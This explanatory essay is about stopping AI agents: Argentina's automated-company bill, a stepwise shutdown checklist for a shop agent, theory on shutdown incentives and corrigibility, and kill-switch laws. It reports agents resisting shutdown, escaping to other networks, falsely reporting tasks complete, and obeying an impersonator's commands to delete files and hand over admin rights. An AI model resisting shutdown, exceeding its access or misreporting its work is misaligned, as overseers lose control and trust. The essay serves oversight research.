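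On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress the broadest proposal so far, a bill to overhaul the country's companies law. According to El Cronista, current law does not provide for a company without people behind it, either as members or as representatives of a member company. The bill would let companies do business without employees, through AI agents or other autonomous systems, as described in Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a separate form of company for DAOs.

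President Javier Milei defended the idea in the *Financial Times*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog article that argues for the A-corp, partly agrees with both. It welcomes the rule that an automated company must pay for the harm its agents cause, but criticises the bill for leaving out the registry, the keys and the disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim would have a right to compensation but no good way to find out which company owed it. The article also says that the required name would label the company without restraining it.

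Other parts of the bill could make the owner harder to find. Marval notes that the bill would let single-member companies own other single-member companies, which would allow long chains of ownership. It would also forbid public registries from restricting what the law allows, so a registry might not be able to add stricter disclosure rules.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The debate stalled, then resumed in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

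A separate bill in the lower house (the Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and it provides for identifying a company's real owners, which the A-corp's proponents think the government's version lacks.

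## What has to stop before the system has stopped?

A register of owners would give a court someone to address its orders to. Suppose a judge tells the shop's owner to switch the agent off by Monday evening. The owner closes the agent's window and reports that the agent is off, but the nightly job still buys the phone cases.

### What a stopped process leaves behind

Closing the window ends the programs that depend on it. The following can carry on without it:

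- other instances of the model on other machines;
- sub-agents, if they run at another company or the harness doesn't pass the stop on to them;
- scheduled jobs;
- rented servers;
- programs that hold money and pay it out by rule, including blockchain programs that nobody can alter;
- people who are carrying out the agent's instructions;
- live credentials;
- notes that another model can read and act on.

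Most of these keep doing things, so somebody will probably notice a bill, a delivery or a visitor eventually. Credentials and notes are harder to notice because they do nothing until somebody or something uses them. Even a determined search can miss an active item. In its July clean-up, for example, OpenAI found a saved version of the model six days late.

### Switching off the shop agent, in order

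Suppose it is 4 p.m. on Monday. The main agent and both sub-agents are working, the nightly job will run at 2 a.m., the wallet holds $2,000 and the forgotten server from March is still on. The owner wants to retire the agent for good.

| Step | Who acts | Why at this point | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause the main agent and both sub-agents, but let any payment in progress finish | Owner; the company running a sub-agent's model, if that sub-agent carries on | A running agent could replace whatever the later steps remove | No new requests in the harness's log or at the model companies |
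| 2. Delete the nightly job | Owner, at the cloud company | It would start a fresh instance at 2 a.m. | The job is gone from the cloud company's list, and no server starts that night |
| 3. Copy the notes and logs to a place the agent can't reach | Owner | They may hold the only record of an account, or the only key to a wallet | The copies open on the owner's own computer |
| 4. Move the money out of the wallet | Owner, or the company that keeps the wallet | Deleting a server could destroy the only key | The wallet's balance is zero |
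| 5. Change the mailbox password and revoke every other credential | Owner; each service | A copied key could start new servers as fast as the owner deleted old ones | Each service refuses the old credential |
| 6. Delete the servers | Owner; any hosting company the agent used | The revoked keys can't replace them | The list of machines is empty, and the charges stop |
| 7. Call the photographer and the suppliers | Owner | The notes and the mailbox now show what the agent promised | They confirm what they have cancelled and what the shop still owes |
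| 8. Store the notes where no other agent will load them | Owner | The owner has finished using them | The shop's next agent starts without the old plans |

The order can change with the circumstances. Many computers run a small program that restarts another program whenever it stops. If one of these restarted the shop agent within ten seconds, the owner would have to remove the restarting program before step 1. The nightly job is less urgent because the owner has ten hours to deal with it. The call to a supplier should move to the top if a van is leaving at five.

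An owner who can't find every running instance should start with the credentials, since revoking a key cuts off everything that uses it at once. But an agent that is still running without its keys has time to look for others. OpenAI's agents turned to OpenAI's own network after Hugging Face shut them out.

The owner should change the mailbox's password but not close the mailbox yet. Suppose the agent used $100 from the wallet to open an account at a second hosting company, and the only trace is a welcome email. The owner can use the mailbox to reset that account's password and delete its server. Without the mailbox, the owner would have to persuade the hosting company, which has never heard of the shop, to delete the server.

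Letting the agent finish and record a payment also prevents duplicate orders. If it stops after paying for $150 of candles but before recording the order, the next person or program to read the notes will see that candles are low and buy them again.

None of the checks in the last column relies on the agent's own report. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, saved memories and control of their own virtual machines. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, and it did not properly check that the secret was gone.

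A night without activity is also weak evidence that the system has stopped. The scheduled jobs in that study often failed to run because of software faults, so a job that does nothing at 2 a.m. on Tuesday may still run on Wednesday. The owner should therefore check the cloud company's list as well. If the list is incomplete or unavailable, the owner has to keep watching for longer than the longest gap between runs. For a monthly job, that means more than a month.

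### Would the agent let anyone press the button?

These steps assume that the agent doesn't interfere. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design an agent that wouldn't. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even when it changes itself or creates new systems.

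Researchers have studied a small version of the problem with one shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The agent earns points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed number of points, *c*, for shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose the normal work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the button. By giving up 5 of the 100 points, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

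- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c* = 50 + 0.5*c*
- prevent the press: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1*c* = 85.5 + 0.1*c*
- cause the press: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9*c* = 9.5 + 0.9*c*

The agent does better by preventing the press than by leaving the button alone if *c* is below 88.75, and better by causing the press if *c* is above 101.25. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, too small a reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to protect itself, and too large a reward gives it a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Setting *c* at 100 makes the agent indifferent, so it leaves the button alone.

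Indifference doesn't solve the problem of sub-agents, because an agent that doesn't care about its own shutdown button has no reason to spend extra resources on a sub-agent that has one. Soares and colleagues therefore also require that an agent have reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those obey shutdown commands too. They knew of no design that met all their conditions. Later work kept the condition on sub-agents. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only when any sub-agents are too, and Nayebi (2026) calls the requirement "corrigible progeny".

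*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that apply to a wider range of agents, including some that don't maximise a score. In these theorems, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it acts as though it does.

1. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
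3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a cost now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a higher cost.

The earlier numbers illustrate the third theorem. If *c* is zero, cutting the chance of a press from 50% to 10% is worth 40 points. If the press would come in ten days, an agent that values a point 10% less for each day of waiting would give up about 14 points today to influence the button, while one that values it only 1% less would give up about 36. The owner can't simply ask for less patience, because the more patient agent is also more likely to plan ahead, for example by ordering Christmas candles in October.

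In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such results show dangerous AI would be hard to switch off. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about the consequences of its choice, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working but still stop when asked.

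Thorstad also thinks people read too much into the experiments. In Palisade Research's larger study of thirteen models, the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut that to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These tests involved unfinished maths problems and nothing dangerous.

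*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), emphasises a less reassuring result from the same study. Most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it moved from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions where a developer would naturally put it. Clearer wording helps, but relying on it alone seems unwise when the owner can revoke a key.

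Neither theory covers the owner's last few steps. Soares and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined what counts as shutting down, and they acknowledge that defining it safely is itself a hard problem. Thornley's model has one button, which shuts the agent down immediately, and it leaves out sub-agents. Even if the shop agent stopped as soon as the owner asked, the second hosting company would keep charging and the photographer would still turn up. The rule about sub-agents doesn't apply to the company or the photographer because the agent didn't build them, and they never agreed to stop when its button is pressed.

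An agent could also use other people's resources to make its own shutdown matter less to its goal. If its goal is full shelves, it could place a standing order for a year of candles. It would then have less reason to resist a shutdown, but the candles would keep arriving afterward until the owner cancelled the order.

### From the escalator to the agent

Once several companies have to act, somebody has to decide who may stop what. Perez divides this into four questions: what people can physically or technically interrupt (*technical affordances*), who may do it (*interruption authority*), what evidence justifies a stop (*epistemic triggers*), and whose knowledge counts (*epistemic standing*).

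The answers are simplest for an escalator, because the danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and stopping is usually safe. People can still fail to press the button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his neck. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

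A chemical plant needs a *sequenced* stop, in which trained staff shut it down in a set order, because cutting the power suddenly can cause the explosion or leak they are trying to prevent. A railway needs a *networked* stop, because halting one train affects those behind it, and the passenger who sees the danger has to contact a driver and a control room.

Perez's fourth kind is agentic AI, which combines these difficulties, and the system may also work around the stop. For the shop at 2 a.m., the cloud company has the means to switch off the server. The owner has the authority, but is asleep. The phone case supplier has the best evidence that something is wrong, because candle shops don't normally order 300 phone cases, but no procedure gives the supplier a say.

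Perez lists six places where somebody could halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and work can continue at one after another is halted. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs. Halting the agent at any of the six doesn't recall an email it has sent or reverse a payment it has made. In the July intrusion, the agents coordinated through a message board, which is a seventh place where somebody could halt them.

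### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez also examined incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Perez removed cases in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it only 32 times, while companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it 209 times.

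The 80% figure doesn't mean people stood by each time. A car crash can be over in seconds, and withdrawing a product after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop under Perez's rules. The database also probably misses many systems that somebody quietly switched off in time.

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding, each classifying every incident without seeing the other's answers. They agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but Perez's statistics imply that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, because "no stop" was such a common answer. They agreed about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules set in advance, and personally decided those that involved agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had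 agreed, and changed five. With errors on that scale, the broad finding that most harmful systems kept running would still hold, but the finer distinctions might not.

One of those distinctions concerns what was missing when a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Across all systems, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agents, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence that agents in general mainly need better off-switches. The data also end in May 2026, before the summer's incidents, and are of little help in understanding an agent whose off-switches exist but belong to five different companies.

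### What would each law switch off?

Perez then surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven have binding requirements for stopping anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. None of the 40 covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, or specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart.

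Two American proposals go further in some respects. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, hasn't become law.

| | What it covers | What somebody could switch off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | The system, through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | The person overseeing the system |
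| SB 1047 | The largest models | The model, its training and every modified version the developer controls | The developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from it | The model's output, all users' access, a single account or pattern of use, or the whole technology | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a serious incident |

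Article 14 comes closest to the owner's problem because it concerns a system in use and requires it to halt "in a safe state". But the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify how to reach one. An agent that stops after paying for candles but before recording the order has halted, though perhaps not safely. Article 14 would apply to the shop agent only if the owner used it for hiring or another high-risk purpose.

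A full shutdown under SB 1047 would also have stopped the training run. That could help with a dangerous model whose developer still had every copy. It would not have covered versions that other people controlled, or the shop's servers, keys and wallet.

The Kill Switch Act allows both narrow and broad measures, so a company could suspend the shop's account without cutting off everyone else. After an order from the Secretary, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

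All those measures apply to the model and access to it. If the model company suspended the shop's account, the agent would stop producing text, but the March server would keep running and anyone with a copy of the cloud key could still use it.

It's also doubtful whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Its definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. That exclusion might not apply, because Hugging Face's live servers were hardly a controlled environment. But the bill covers companies that make their technology available to others, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never offered to customers. Since agents escaping from laboratories prompted the bill, it should probably cover unreleased models too.

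### Stopping too much, or for the wrong person

A stop can also harm people who have nothing to do with the problem. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including people the order wasn't aimed at. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, more than two weeks after the order.

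The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose a neighbouring bakery keeps its ordering page in the shop's cloud account to save money. If the cloud company suspends the whole account because of the agent's phone cases, the bakery loses its weekend orders. The cloud company could avoid this by suspending only the agent's key and servers, but it has to know which ones those are. The footprint ledger would therefore protect the bakery as well as the owner.

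SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act both take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure, a category that wouldn't include a small business such as a bakery. Under the Kill Switch Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. Users would get a notice where practicable, but they couldn't appeal under the bill. Perez wants emergency orders to identify the activity they target, limit disruption to other users, expire unless renewed and set conditions for resuming.

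An agent can also stop for somebody who has no right to stop it. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a person who wasn't an agent's owner changed his display name to match the owner's and gave the agent instructions. Relying mainly on the name and the tone of the conversation, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. An agent trained only to accept shutdown more readily could be even easier to fool.

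Perez concludes that something outside the agent should check who is giving a stop command and whether that person is allowed to give it. The agent then can't refuse a valid command, and a stranger can't talk it into accepting a false one. But strict checks also slow down the people most likely to see a problem first, such as the moderator of the German wiki, who had no login at OpenAI, and the phone case supplier, who has none at the shop.

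The stranger did most of the damage through the deletion and the handover, and stopping the system requires neither. So it makes sense to ask for little proof before a pause and much more before anything permanent. The shop could let a supplier put any order on hold for twelve hours by replying to the confirmation email, so a prankster who got hold of that email would delay the candles by half a day. Only the owner, signed in at the cloud company, could delete a server.
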